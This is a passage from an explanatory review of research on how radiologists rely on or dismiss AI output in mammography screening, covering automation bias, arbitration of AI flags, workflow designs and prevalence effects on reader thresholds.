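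Average reading time hardly changed, at 29.4 seconds unaided and 30.8 with AI, because the radiologists spent five seconds less on low-risk mammograms (20.1 instead of 25.1) and more than ten seconds longer on medium-high-risk ones (47.2 instead of 36.7). Since most women in real screening are at low risk, the same behaviour could save time overall. AuntMinnie reports that Taib's readers also took longer on mammograms with more marks, with a median of 25 seconds for those without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Mammograms with many marks are probably harder to read in themselves, which may explain some of that difference.

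The 12 radiologists' results also became more alike. Reading alone, their sensitivities ranged from 65% to 91% and their specificities from 76% to 99%. With AI, the ranges narrowed to 80–93% and 83–97%. For one radiologist with 32 years' experience, sensitivity rose from 76% to 91% with AI, while specificity fell from 99% to 83%. Seeing the same AI scores could have made the radiologists' readings more similar, but the ranges might have narrowed even without AI through regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

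### The reasons residents gave

Eye tracking can show where readers looked but not why they changed a decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging for their reasons. The residents gave each of 223 breasts a BI-RADS category and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they saw the images again, with their original answers and the output of a commercial AI tool. If they changed an answer, they chose one of three reasons: the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, they trusted the AI over their first judgement, or some other or unclear reason.

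The residents changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings. They said that the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked in 79 of these, and that they trusted it over their own judgement in 70. Decision support is meant to help readers notice overlooked findings, but the changes based on trust suggest that residents sometimes deferred to the AI without having seen anything new. In another 325 readings they changed only their confidence, and trust in the AI was the reason for 271 of those changes.

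Residents mostly changed the category in the direction of the AI's output. When the AI rated a breast highly suspicious, they raised the category 63 times and lowered it 3 times. When the AI found nothing, they lowered the category 67 times and raised it 12 times. Some of these reductions may result from the false reassurance that Alberdi and colleagues described with CAD.

Of the 216 changes, 131 brought residents closer to the category chosen by two experts and 80 took them further away. Exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. Residents improved more on the more consequential question of which breasts belonged in category 4 or 5, where they identified 72.0% of the experts' choices without AI and 82.3% with it. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%. Confidence therefore grew much more than exact agreement, which is worrying because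 residents rarely revised an answer they felt sure of. They changed the category in 27.0% of readings with an initial confidence of 2 but in only 3.6% of those with an initial confidence of 5.

No group of residents repeated the task without AI, so some of the changes may reflect a second look. Nearly half of the examinations were for women with symptoms or an abnormal ultrasound, not for routine screening. The reasons residents gave for changing their minds may also be unreliable, because people do not always know their reasons and the questionnaire offered only three options.

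### How far the results apply to real screening

The experiments contain far more AI errors than a clinic would see. Dratsch's simulated system was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms, and Taib's tool was wrong on 28 of 60. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, a Milan study of heatmaps altered 30% of its AI's recommendations. These studies can estimate how a reader responds to a mistake, but not how many women such mistakes would affect, which also depends on how often the AI errs in practice and how much its correct output helps.

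Frequent AI errors in the experiments may make readers less trusting than they would be at work. A reader in a clinic might see hundreds of correct results in a row, which is a much stronger reason for trust than the ten practice mammograms in Dratsch's study. But Taib's readers had little experience of working with AI, and regular users may learn where a particular tool tends to fail. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

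Readers also behave differently in a test than in real screening. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reading a cancer-rich set without AI had markedly higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the original screening readers on the same examinations. They may have been quicker to recall women because they expected more cancers and because their recalls would not send healthy women for tests. With AI, their sensitivity fell by 7%, specificity rose by 28% and reading time dropped by 38%. In real screening, where cancer is rare and readers already hesitate to recall, the absence of an AI mark could have a larger or smaller effect than it does in a test.

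Working conditions also differ between studies and clinics. Each Dutch screening radiologist on duty reads almost 270 examinations on an average day, according to an estimate in Gommers. Radiologists may be more tempted to accept the AI's reassurance under that workload than in a study session. But the radiologists in the 12-reader experiment had no earlier mammograms to compare, and in a clinic a visible change since the last round could give a reader grounds to overrule a low AI score.

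Taib's readers, the residents and the 12 Dutch radiologists all read unaided first and with AI second, which is a weakness because memory, practice or boredom could have affected the second reading. The nine-reader experiment randomised the order, and misleading output still made radiologists perform worse, so order alone is unlikely to explain the harm.

Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the fall from 71% to 39%, because the researchers chose mammograms that the AI got wrong, judged against the woman's true diagnosis, rather than ones on which readers did unusually well the first time. It is more of a concern with single examples, such as the 50-year-old whose recalls halved, because researchers tend to illustrate their papers with mammograms on which many readers changed their minds.

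These studies included few readers and few cancers. In Taib's study, each missed cancer lowered a reader's sensitivity by seven percentage points, so the 32-point drop means that the typical reader missed four or five more cancers. Sánchez treats both that result and Dratsch's as signals that need confirmation, not as estimates of what happens in practice. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because readers did worse with misleading output in studies that used different software and different radiologists.

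Most of these studies measured people reading alone. Under double reading, a second reader could catch a cancer that the first dismissed because the AI had not marked it. That protection would be weaker if both readers saw the same AI output, because both could then dismiss the cancer for the same reason.

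## When do readers dismiss an AI that is right?

Readers can also make the opposite mistake, under-reliance, by dismissing a correct flag. Double reading is a good setting for studying this because the same arbitration panel reviews flags from the AI and from human readers.

### What a Stockholm panel did with AI flags

The ScreenTrustCAD trial ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI tool from Lunit read each mammogram without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged it, a panel of two radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. The panel could see the AI's overall score and an outline and score for each suspicious area. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) found that one radiologist plus AI detected at least as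 many cancers as two radiologists.

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) later looked at how the panel had treated flags from different readers. It covered 54,991 women, 5,489 of whom had a flagged mammogram.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Positive predictive value | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
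| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 28.3 |

When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the panel recalled the woman about a third as often as when only one radiologist had, yet it found twice as many cancers among the AI's flags. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that the positive predictive value for invasive cancer was 13% for AI-only flags and about 3% for flags from one radiologist, so ductal carcinoma in situ does not explain the whole gap.

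One of the 19 women was 55 years old and had a 9 mm invasive tumour that had spread to a lymph node. The AI gave her mammogram a score of 73. Another was 49 and had a 6 mm invasive tumour. Her mammogram scored 54, barely above the operating point of 53.4. Both radiologists had cleared both mammograms.

Dembrower and colleagues concluded that radiologists seemed to rely less on the AI than on a colleague, which could reduce the AI's benefit. Grimm (2025) went further in the title of the journal's accompanying editorial, *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*.

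### How a stricter panel raises the positive predictive value

A panel can produce a high positive predictive value for AI-only flags just by being strict about which women it recalls, so the high value doesn't prove that this panel was too sceptical. If the panel had ranked all 1,886 AI-only flags by how suspicious they looked and recalled women from the top of the list, the first recalls would have been the most likely to find cancer, and going further down the list would usually have lowered the positive predictive value.

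If the panel had recalled the same share of AI-only flags as of single-radiologist flags, it would have recalled 267 women instead of 86. If none of the additional 181 women had cancer, the positive predictive value would have been 7.1%. The panel's strictness towards AI-only flags could therefore account for most of the gap between 22% and 3.4%. The rest reflects the number of cancers found, 19 among the AI's flags and nine among the radiologists'. This remainder does not measure how many cancers were among the 1,800 AI-only flags that the panel dismissed.

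*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports the same trade-off. The original screening radiologists flagged 34% of the 758 examinations, with a sensitivity of 64% and a positive predictive value of 93%. The radiologists who later read the same cancer-rich set without AI flagged 59%, with a higher sensitivity (84%) but a lower positive predictive value (72%).

The Stockholm panel might also have recalled few of the women flagged only by the AI because it saw nothing suspicious on their mammograms. Two radiologists had already passed each of these mammograms, so two more would probably pass most of them too, even if they trusted the AI. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers acknowledged this possibility. In their 2023 paper, Dembrower and colleagues suggested that knowing two colleagues had found nothing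 also made the panel more likely to dismiss the flag.

Other research also suggests that these cancers are hard for people to see. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, 14 radiologists examined 26 cancers that either the AI or the human readers had missed, and often described the tumours as having low visibility or indistinct margins. The tumours that people had missed were larger, with a median size of 21 mm, compared with 9 mm for those the AI had missed.

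The panel also gave little weight to the absence of an AI flag. It recalled 623 women whom one or both radiologists had flagged but the AI had not, and found cancer in 18 of them. Clearing all 623 would have spared 605 women unnecessary tests but missed 18 cancers, about one in 13 of the cancers in the table. Whether the panel relied too little on the AI here depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary recall.

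### What interval cancers could add

A more direct test would be to follow the women whose flags the panel dismissed. The panel dismissed 1,800 flags raised by the AI alone and 1,595 raised by one radiologist alone. If more interval cancers appeared in the first group, the panel had probably dismissed more cancers flagged by the AI than by radiologists. Researchers would need to check that each tumour grew where the AI had outlined it, because a flag in the wrong place could be right only by luck.

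Researchers would also need to judge whether the tumour was visible on the original mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 37. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers and classed 41% of the earlier screens as true negatives. Slow-growing tumours are a further problem because they may not be found until the next screening round.

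According to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024), Dembrower expected interval-cancer results from ScreenTrustCAD by June 2025. At a European breast imaging meeting that September, the Vienna radiologist Pascal Baltzer still called interval-cancer data the next step for AI screening research, Nicholls reported in *One AI, one radiologist*.

The hospital's panels became stricter after it replaced one of its two readers with the AI in June 2023. Judging by figures in AuntMinnie, they recalled about 29% of flagged women, down from 38% with two human readers. Some of that drop was warranted, because the share of flagged women who turned out to have cancer also fell, from 7.7% to 6.7%. According to Nicholls, Dembrower said colleagues had been sceptical at first.

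### What British arbitrators did with later cancers

The London study by Warren and colleagues had the long follow-up that the Stockholm analysis lacked. They selected 50,000 women, most of them screened in 2016, and counted all cancers diagnosed within 39 months. They compared the original two human readers with the first reader paired with Google's AI.

When either combination produced a case for arbitration, two readers from a group of 22 reviewed it again. The group consisted of 18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers. They had an average of 13.5 years' experience, and only one had used AI before. Each pair viewed the current mammograms and any from the previous round before seeing the earlier readers' notes. If the AI was the second reader, its boxes appeared at the same time as the first reader's notes.

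The pairs made 8,732 arbitration decisions. The counts of cancers in the table follow from the published percentages.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Recall rate | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| 352 cancers found by the original screening: flagged, then recalled | 352, then 326 | 349, then 325 |
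| 136 interval cancers: flagged, then recalled | 21, then 8 | 44, then 12 |
| 235 cancers found at the next round: flagged, then recalled | 30, then 13 | 80, then 19 |

The AI combination was non-inferior for both sensitivity and specificity, using the study's margin of five percentage points. That margin is wide for specificity, because a five-point fall would have more than doubled the recall rate. The actual results were much closer, and specificity was slightly higher when AI was the second reader.

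Reading time fell by an estimated 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. The estimate accounts for the women whose mammograms the software could not process. Arbitrations rose by 53% overall, by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall.

Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage on both interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening round. Of the two types combined, arbitrators recalled 31 of the 124 cancers flagged with AI as the second reader and 21 of the 51 flagged by two human readers. Using AI therefore led to 73 more of these cancers being flagged but only ten more being recalled.

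Arbitrators also dismissed most of the later cancers that two human readers had flagged, so distrust of AI does not fully explain the losses. Among cancers that the original screening had caught, arbitrators missed about the same number with two human readers (26) as with AI (24). The difference appeared only among cancers that the original screening had missed, which were presumably harder to see.

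### Why arbitrators overruled 93 correct flags

The AI had correctly flagged 93 women with cancer whom the arbitrators decided not to recall. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 later appeared as interval cancers, and the next screening round found 52. Warren and colleagues checked where the AI had placed its boxes for the 84 women whose tumour location was known.

In 36 of the 84 cases, the AI marked only the wrong place. The study counts these flags as correct because the women had cancer, but an arbitrator who saw nothing suspicious in the marked area was right about it. Even if the clinic had recalled these women, it might have missed the cancer by concentrating on that area.

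Other software makes similar errors. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 interval cancers in women with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips. The tool gave ten of the screening mammograms an intermediate or elevated risk score but marked the right place on only three.

The AI had boxed only the tumour in 24 of the 84 women in the British study, and these are the clearest examples of under-reliance. In another 20, it had boxed the tumour and at least one other area. Four others had more than one cancer, of which the AI had found one and missed another. The overruled cases had an average of 1.27 false boxes per woman, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. These false boxes could have distracted the arbitrators or made the correct box less credible.

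Earlier mammograms probably contributed too. They were available for 75.3% of the 93 women, compared with 50.5% of all the arbitrated cases in which AI was the second reader. Google's software does not use earlier images, whereas human readers do. They usually worry less about an area that has not changed in three years, but a slow-growing cancer can look much the same over that time, so the comparison could have falsely reassured the arbitrators.

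Earlier images influenced decisions only slightly more often in the overruled cases. When earlier images were available, arbitrators said the images had changed the decision in 65.7% of overruled cases and 60.0% of all AI cases. These figures come from the paper's results section; its discussion gives 71% for the overruled cases.

In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 arbitrators said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, five trusted it more, and one did not trust it at all. Twelve considered it unreliable when earlier images were available, and 12 said it flagged too many calcifications. Warren and colleagues suggested having the software take earlier images into account, state the type of abnormality it found and show its confidence in each box.

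Besides these 93 flags, the arbitrators correctly dismissed 2,307 AI flags on women without cancer, so only about one in 26 of the flags they dismissed belonged to a woman with cancer. Recalling every woman whose flag was dismissed would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9% and found at most 93 more cancers. The few flags on women with cancer were hard to recognise as correct, and nearly half of them marked the wrong place.

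People may accept AI flags more often when the software produces fewer. In a German programme, an alert appeared when a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that this happened in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations and that radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about nine cancers per 100 alerts shown, compared with one per 100 AI-only flags in Stockholm. Radiologists who accepted an alert were also reconsidering their own decision rather than overruling two colleagues.

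The instructions given to a panel could also matter. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a British study in which researchers told the panel reviewing AI flags to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with clearly suspicious findings.

### Do readers treat AI marks differently from human ones?

In Stockholm and London, reviewers always knew which flags came from the AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in Strasbourg in which Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) sometimes hid the source. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI tool from Hera-MI provided the first readings.

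Four other radiologists then acted as second readers. For each mammogram, the researchers randomly chose whether to show them marks from the AI or a person and whether to tell them the source. All marks appeared as boxes, so their format did not reveal the source. The second readers could accept, dismiss or add marks, and they made the final decision without arbitration.

The study's abstract gives the AI a sensitivity of 85.2% and a specificity of 79.5%. The AI's own figures were lower. According to the results section, those in the abstract are for the final decisions, made after the second readers had reviewed the AI's marks.

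| First reader | Sensitivity, first reading | Sensitivity, final decision | Specificity, first reading | Specificity, final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

Second readers removed many of the AI's false alarms, but the final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first than when a human did (80.8% correct, compared with 85.0%). Second readers also found fewer additional cancers after an AI reading than after a human one. The readers may have been falsely reassured when the AI left a cancer unmarked, or those cancers may have been harder to find. The cancers the AI missed averaged 10.4 mm, compared with 16.2 mm for those missed by at least one of the human first readers.

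After adjusting for whether the first reading was correct, Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly after an AI reading, mainly because they overturned more of its false alarms.

That may be because the AI's mistakes were easier to recognise, rather than because the readers distrusted it. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on benign macrocalcifications (large, usually harmless calcium deposits), but only 21% of those on benign masses. If radiologists rarely mark harmless calcium deposits, more of their false alarms would be harder to recognise.

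The researchers randomized whether second readers were told if the first reader was AI or human, which makes this a better test of how much the label matters. Second readers corrected an error by the first reader in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not. The abstract attributes this increase to revealing that the first reader was AI. But the reported test statistic matches 84 and 60 corrections out of 440 readings in each condition, which would be all the readings, including those with a human first reader. Second readers therefore appear to have corrected more errors when they knew the source, whether it was the AI or a colleague.

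Second readers dismissed 13 correct marks, all from the AI. That was roughly one in 12 of the AI's correct marks, if it read first in about half of the cases as the design intended. The researchers revealed the source in seven of the 13 cases and hid it in six, so being told that a mark came from AI cannot explain all the dismissals, though readers might sometimes have guessed the source from the kinds of areas the AI marked. Most of the dismissed cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. At least one of the mammograms also had a false mark in the other breast.

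These comparisons are more useful than the error rates because the readers had no earlier mammograms and the AI's operating point produced many false alarms. At a realistic cancer rate, the researchers estimated that the readers would have recalled 208 of every 1,000 women after an AI reading and 168 after a human one, both far more than in any of the screening programmes described so far.

Research outside mammography has also produced mixed findings on whether people judge machines more harshly than humans. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which inaccurate advice reduced accuracy regardless of its supposed source. It also cites a study in which people penalised machine experts more than human experts for the same error rate.

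### How this fits with automation bias

The same reader could miss one cancer because the AI did not mark it and dismiss the AI's correct mark on another. The studies of automation bias and under-reliance differed in who saw the AI's output, when they saw it and what it looked like.

| Study | Who made the decision | When the AI output appeared | What they saw | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
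| Dratsch and colleagues | One radiologist | With the mammogram | A suggested BI-RADS category | Followed wrong categories |
| Taib and colleagues | One reader | With the mammogram | Marks on suspicious areas | Missed cancers the AI had not marked |
| Dembrower and colleagues | Two radiologists | After three independent readings | Outlines and scores | Recalled few women flagged only by the AI |
| Warren and colleagues | Two readers | After they had looked at the images | Boxes without scores | Dismissed correct flags, many in the wrong place |

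An arbitration panel reviews only mammograms that a person or the AI has flagged, so the Stockholm and London studies could show how people respond to flags, but not whether a missing mark would have falsely reassured them. Taib's readers saw both flagged and unflagged mammograms. With AI, they missed more of the cancers it hadn't marked than they did without it, but recalled fewer of the women it had wrongly flagged.

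In real screening, a reader who dismisses most flags raised only by the AI and trusts most mammograms it leaves unmarked will usually be right. Only 19 of the 1,886 AI-only flags in Stockholm led to a cancer diagnosis, and an unmarked mammogram is nearly always normal. But this reader will miss some cancers that only the AI flagged and some that it left unmarked.

AuntMinnie reports that Taib and colleagues advised manufacturers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. The London results suggest a limit to that advice, because if the software marks more areas in order to miss fewer cancers, readers may become less willing to believe the correct marks.

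Flagging alone does not explain why readers dismiss the AI, because the radiologists in Dratsch's study often followed it when it chose too high a category. They were reading alone and saw its suggestion from the start. A category also gives the reader a complete answer to adopt, whereas a box only marks an area to examine. The London arbitrators had already looked at the mammograms when the AI's boxes appeared, and in Stockholm two colleagues had already cleared every mammogram that only the AI had flagged. Readers in that position might anchor on the human judgement instead of the AI's.

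Experience could also help explain the difference. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were the most likely to follow a category that was too high, while the radiologists in Stockholm had a median of 17 years' experience. Showing scores did not prevent dismissals in Stockholm, where the panel still recalled few of the women whom only the AI had flagged.

No study has yet varied all of these conditions while keeping the mammograms and software the same. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that researchers from MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial, are running their AI on the control group's mammograms, which radiologists had read without it. The researchers can then compare how radiologists read similarly scored mammograms when they could see the AI's output and when they could not.

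Readers may also come to disagree with the AI less as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined five years of AI use in diagnosing pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. Radiologists came to agree with the AI more, especially those who had disagreed with it most, although large differences between individuals remained. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have started checking it less carefully. A breast screening service that monitored only how often its readers disagreed with the AI would also struggle to tell which had happened.

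## Where can AI sit in the reading process, and how does each place change errors?

Whether anyone can correct an AI mistake depends on who looks at the mammogram after the software scores it. The table shows who can catch each kind of mistake in six workflow designs.

| Place of the AI | Who can catch a cancer the AI missed | Who can catch its false alarm | Bias most likely to act |
|---|---|---|---|
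| Marks during reading | The reader who sees the marks | The same reader | False reassurance where no mark appears |
| Marks after a first reading | The reader, before the marks appear | The same reader | Anchoring, if the reader drops a correct first decision |
| Second reader with arbitration | The human first reader | The arbitrators | Under-reliance on flags from the AI alone |
| Triage to one or two readers | The only reader of a low-scoring mammogram | The readers of a high-scoring one | A shift in how readily readers recall women |
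| Extra check after human reading | The people who read it first | The panel that reviews the flag | Under-reliance, because colleagues have already cleared the woman |
| Clearance without human reading | Nobody | The readers of the remaining mammograms | None on cleared mammograms |

Services can combine these designs. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the software also gave those radiologists decision support, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

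### Marks that a reader sees

When AI marks appear during reading, the reader sees them at once or on request and makes a single decision. In a single-reader service, nobody else can correct the AI's missed cancers or false marks, and its output can influence the reader throughout the search.

When the AI's marks appear only after the reader has finished a first reading, a missing mark cannot shorten that first search. The reader can still withdraw a recall because the AI did not mark the area, as with CAD. A service could forbid such withdrawals, but then the AI could not prevent unnecessary recalls of healthy women.

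### When the gain from marks outweighs the loss

A simple model separates the cancers that the AI marks from those it misses. Let *a* be the AI's sensitivity, *s1* the reader's sensitivity on cancers the AI marks, and *s0* the reader's sensitivity on cancers it misses. Then:

aided reader's sensitivity = *a* × *s1* + (1 − *a*) × *s0*

Suppose the AI marks 80% of cancers and the reader recalls 90% of the women whose cancers it marks. This example uses two values for *s0*, the medians Taib and colleagues measured on cancers their AI had missed: 71% when readers worked unaided and 39% when they used AI.

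- If the missing marks do not affect the reader, sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.71 = 86.2%.
- If they reassure the reader as much as in the experiment, it is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.39 = 79.8%.

The difference is about four missed cancers among 60 women with cancer. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because both values of *s0* come from a deliberately hard test set. Nobody has measured *s0* in routine screening.

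To find out whether the reader is better off with AI, one also needs the reader's unaided sensitivity on the cancers the AI marks. AI support raises overall sensitivity if *a* times the gain on marked cancers exceeds (1 − *a*) times the loss on missed ones. The break-even gain is therefore:

gain needed in *s1* = (1 − *a*) / *a* × loss in *s0*

With *a* at 0.80, the multiplier is 0.25, so a reader who loses 32 percentage points on the cancers the AI misses must gain 8 points on those it marks to break even. A reader who detects 90% of marked cancers with AI would break even if they detected 82% of them unaided. If they already detected 86% unaided, they would detect fewer cancers overall with AI, despite improving on the 80% of cancers it marks.

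A gain of 8 points is plausible but not assured. In the Dutch experiment with 12 radiologists, sensitivity on the 71 cancers that the AI rated medium-high or very high rose by about 6 points, from about 84% to 90%, which would fall short. But those radiologists needed a gain of less than half a point to break even, because the AI gave lower ratings to only four cancers and sensitivity on those fell by about 6 points.

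For the same 32-point loss, the break-even gain falls from about 14 points if the AI finds 70% of cancers to less than 4 points if it finds 90%. The loss also depends on which cancers the AI misses. If the reader would rarely have found them without the AI, false reassurance can do little further harm. This matters when comparing published sensitivities. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, Google's system found only 54.1% of cancers over 39 months, but first readers found only 43.7%, and some of the remaining tumours were probably not visible to anyone.

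The same reasoning applies to healthy women. If the AI leaves 94% of them unmarked, a one-point rise in the reader's specificity on unmarked mammograms outweighs a 15-point fall on marked ones. Reassurance from an unmarked mammogram can therefore reduce false recalls considerably but also cause readers to miss cancers.

### What a separate second reading adds

When AI serves as the second reader, the first reader never sees its output, so the AI's failure to mark a cancer cannot mislead them. Arbitration settles disagreements between the two, as it does between two human readers.

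Before arbitration, this design misses a cancer only if both the reader and the AI miss it. If a reader found 45 of 60 cancers (75%), an AI found 48 (80%), and their errors were independent, the chance that both missed a given cancer would be 0.25 × 0.20, or 5%. Together they would miss three of the 60 cancers and flag 57, compared with the 48 to 52 that the aided reader found in the model above.

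Their errors are unlikely to be independent, because some cancers are harder than others for both people and software to find. Suppose 40 of the 60 are easy and 20 are hard. The reader finds 38 of the easy cancers and seven of the hard ones, while the AI finds 39 and nine. Their overall sensitivities are still 75% and 80%. But even if their errors are independent within each group, they will both miss about seven of the same cancers, more than twice as many as in the first calculation. Keeping the readings separate prevents one reader from influencing the other, but both can still miss the same faint tumour. In the extreme case, the AI would miss only cancers that the reader also missed, and together they would flag 48, just three more than the reader alone.

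Reliability engineers use "diversity" to mean a difference in how two systems fail. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applied the idea to people who work with computer advice. Older CAD provided little of the diversity that readers needed, because in the data that Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed, it mostly marked cancers that people found easy to detect.

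British data suggest that human readers and modern AI still tend to miss the same cancers. If first readers with a sensitivity of 43.7% and an AI with a sensitivity of 54.1% made independent errors, together they would flag 74% of cancers. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, the first reader and the same AI system together flagged 65.4%. The two human readers in London flagged 55.7%, compared with the 68% expected from two independent readers with a sensitivity of 43.7%. The comparison is rough, because the sensitivities come from a different group of women and the second readers' sensitivity may have differed from the first readers'. Still, both shortfalls are large, as one would expect when the count includes tumours that nobody could yet see.

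An AI may still complement a reader better than another person would if it tends to miss different kinds of cancer. In the Strasbourg experiment, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 15 cancers were missed by at least one human first reader, and four of these appeared as asymmetries or areas of increased density. The AI missed eight, including seven masses and no asymmetries. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern.

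Two readers who make different errors also disagree more often, which leaves more cases for arbitration. Before arbitration in London, the first reader and the AI together flagged 11.8% of women without cancer, compared with 8.7% for two human readers. Arbitration removed most of these false alarms, but it also cut the AI pairing's lead in sensitivity from 9.7 percentage points to 1.2. The benefit of a second reading therefore depends on the arbitrators' decisions as well as on how much the two readers' errors overlap.

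Outcomes also depend on which reader the AI replaces. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish simulation, compared replacing the first reader with replacing the second in the same population. The second readers were more experienced and more accurate than the first readers, so replacing them with AI at the same operating point was expected to lower cancer detection.

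In a more cautious version, the AI replaces the second reader only when it and the first reader both clear the woman. If either flags her, a human second reader examines the mammogram as usual. The British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, calls this workflow "triage negatives". An AI false alarm then leads only to the second reading the woman would have had without AI. If both the first reader and the AI miss a cancer, the mammogram gets no further reading, as with ordinary replacement.

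### How sorting changes the readers' threshold

In triage, the AI scores every mammogram before anyone reads it. High-scoring mammograms go to two readers and the rest go to one. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, the woman loses the second reader who might have caught it.

Sorting also changes how common cancer is in each reader's list. Suppose 10,000 women attend, 60 of them have cancer, and the top-scoring tenth of mammograms contains 51 of the cancers. The high-risk list then has 51 cancers per 1,000 women, while the other list has one per 1,000. Without sorting, every reader would see six per 1,000.

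People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this at a Boston hospital by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each added mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists. Six of the 14 later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

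Radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic but 12% on average in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those tumours were visible. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), though that difference could be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues could not change prevalence without also changing the setting. They argue that lower motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. But a false alarm in a laboratory does not send anyone to a clinic, and that alone could make radiologists more willing to recall patients.

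The usual explanation is a shift in the reader's threshold, meaning how suspicious a finding must look before the reader acts on it. Such a shift can be reasonable, because the same finding may justify recalling a woman in one list and clearing her in another. If an ambiguous finding is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without, a woman who has it has about a 6% chance of cancer in an unsorted list with six cancers per 1,000 women. Her chance is 35% in the high-risk list and 1% in the low-risk list.

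Any cancer the AI scored too low will be in the low-risk list, where readers are least inclined to recall anyone. Few cancers are in that list, so the possible loss is limited. If sensitivity there fell by 18 percentage points, the size of the gap in Boston, readers would miss between one and two more of its nine cancers. A rise in sensitivity of just over three points among the 51 cancers in the high-risk list would make up for that. The low-risk list also contains about nine in ten of the healthy women, so a small rise in specificity there would spare many of them a recall.

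Making cancer seem more common does not necessarily improve a reader's judgement. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes laboratory experiments that added fake targets to a search task resembling breast screening. Participants found more of the targets, but in the second experiment their false alarms almost tripled. They had become more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from harmless shapes.

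### The Swedish reader study

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) examined a cancer-rich list and AI support in the same experiment. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand took 758 screening mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital, half from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Three radiologists shared the double reading and consensus discussion. They read the set first without AI and, six weeks later, with marks and scores from Lunit's software. Nobody told them what proportion of the women had cancer.

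| | Original screening | Cancer-rich list, without AI | Cancer-rich list, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity after consensus | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity after consensus | 98% | 67% | 86% |
| Average reading time | Not given | 21 seconds | 13 seconds |

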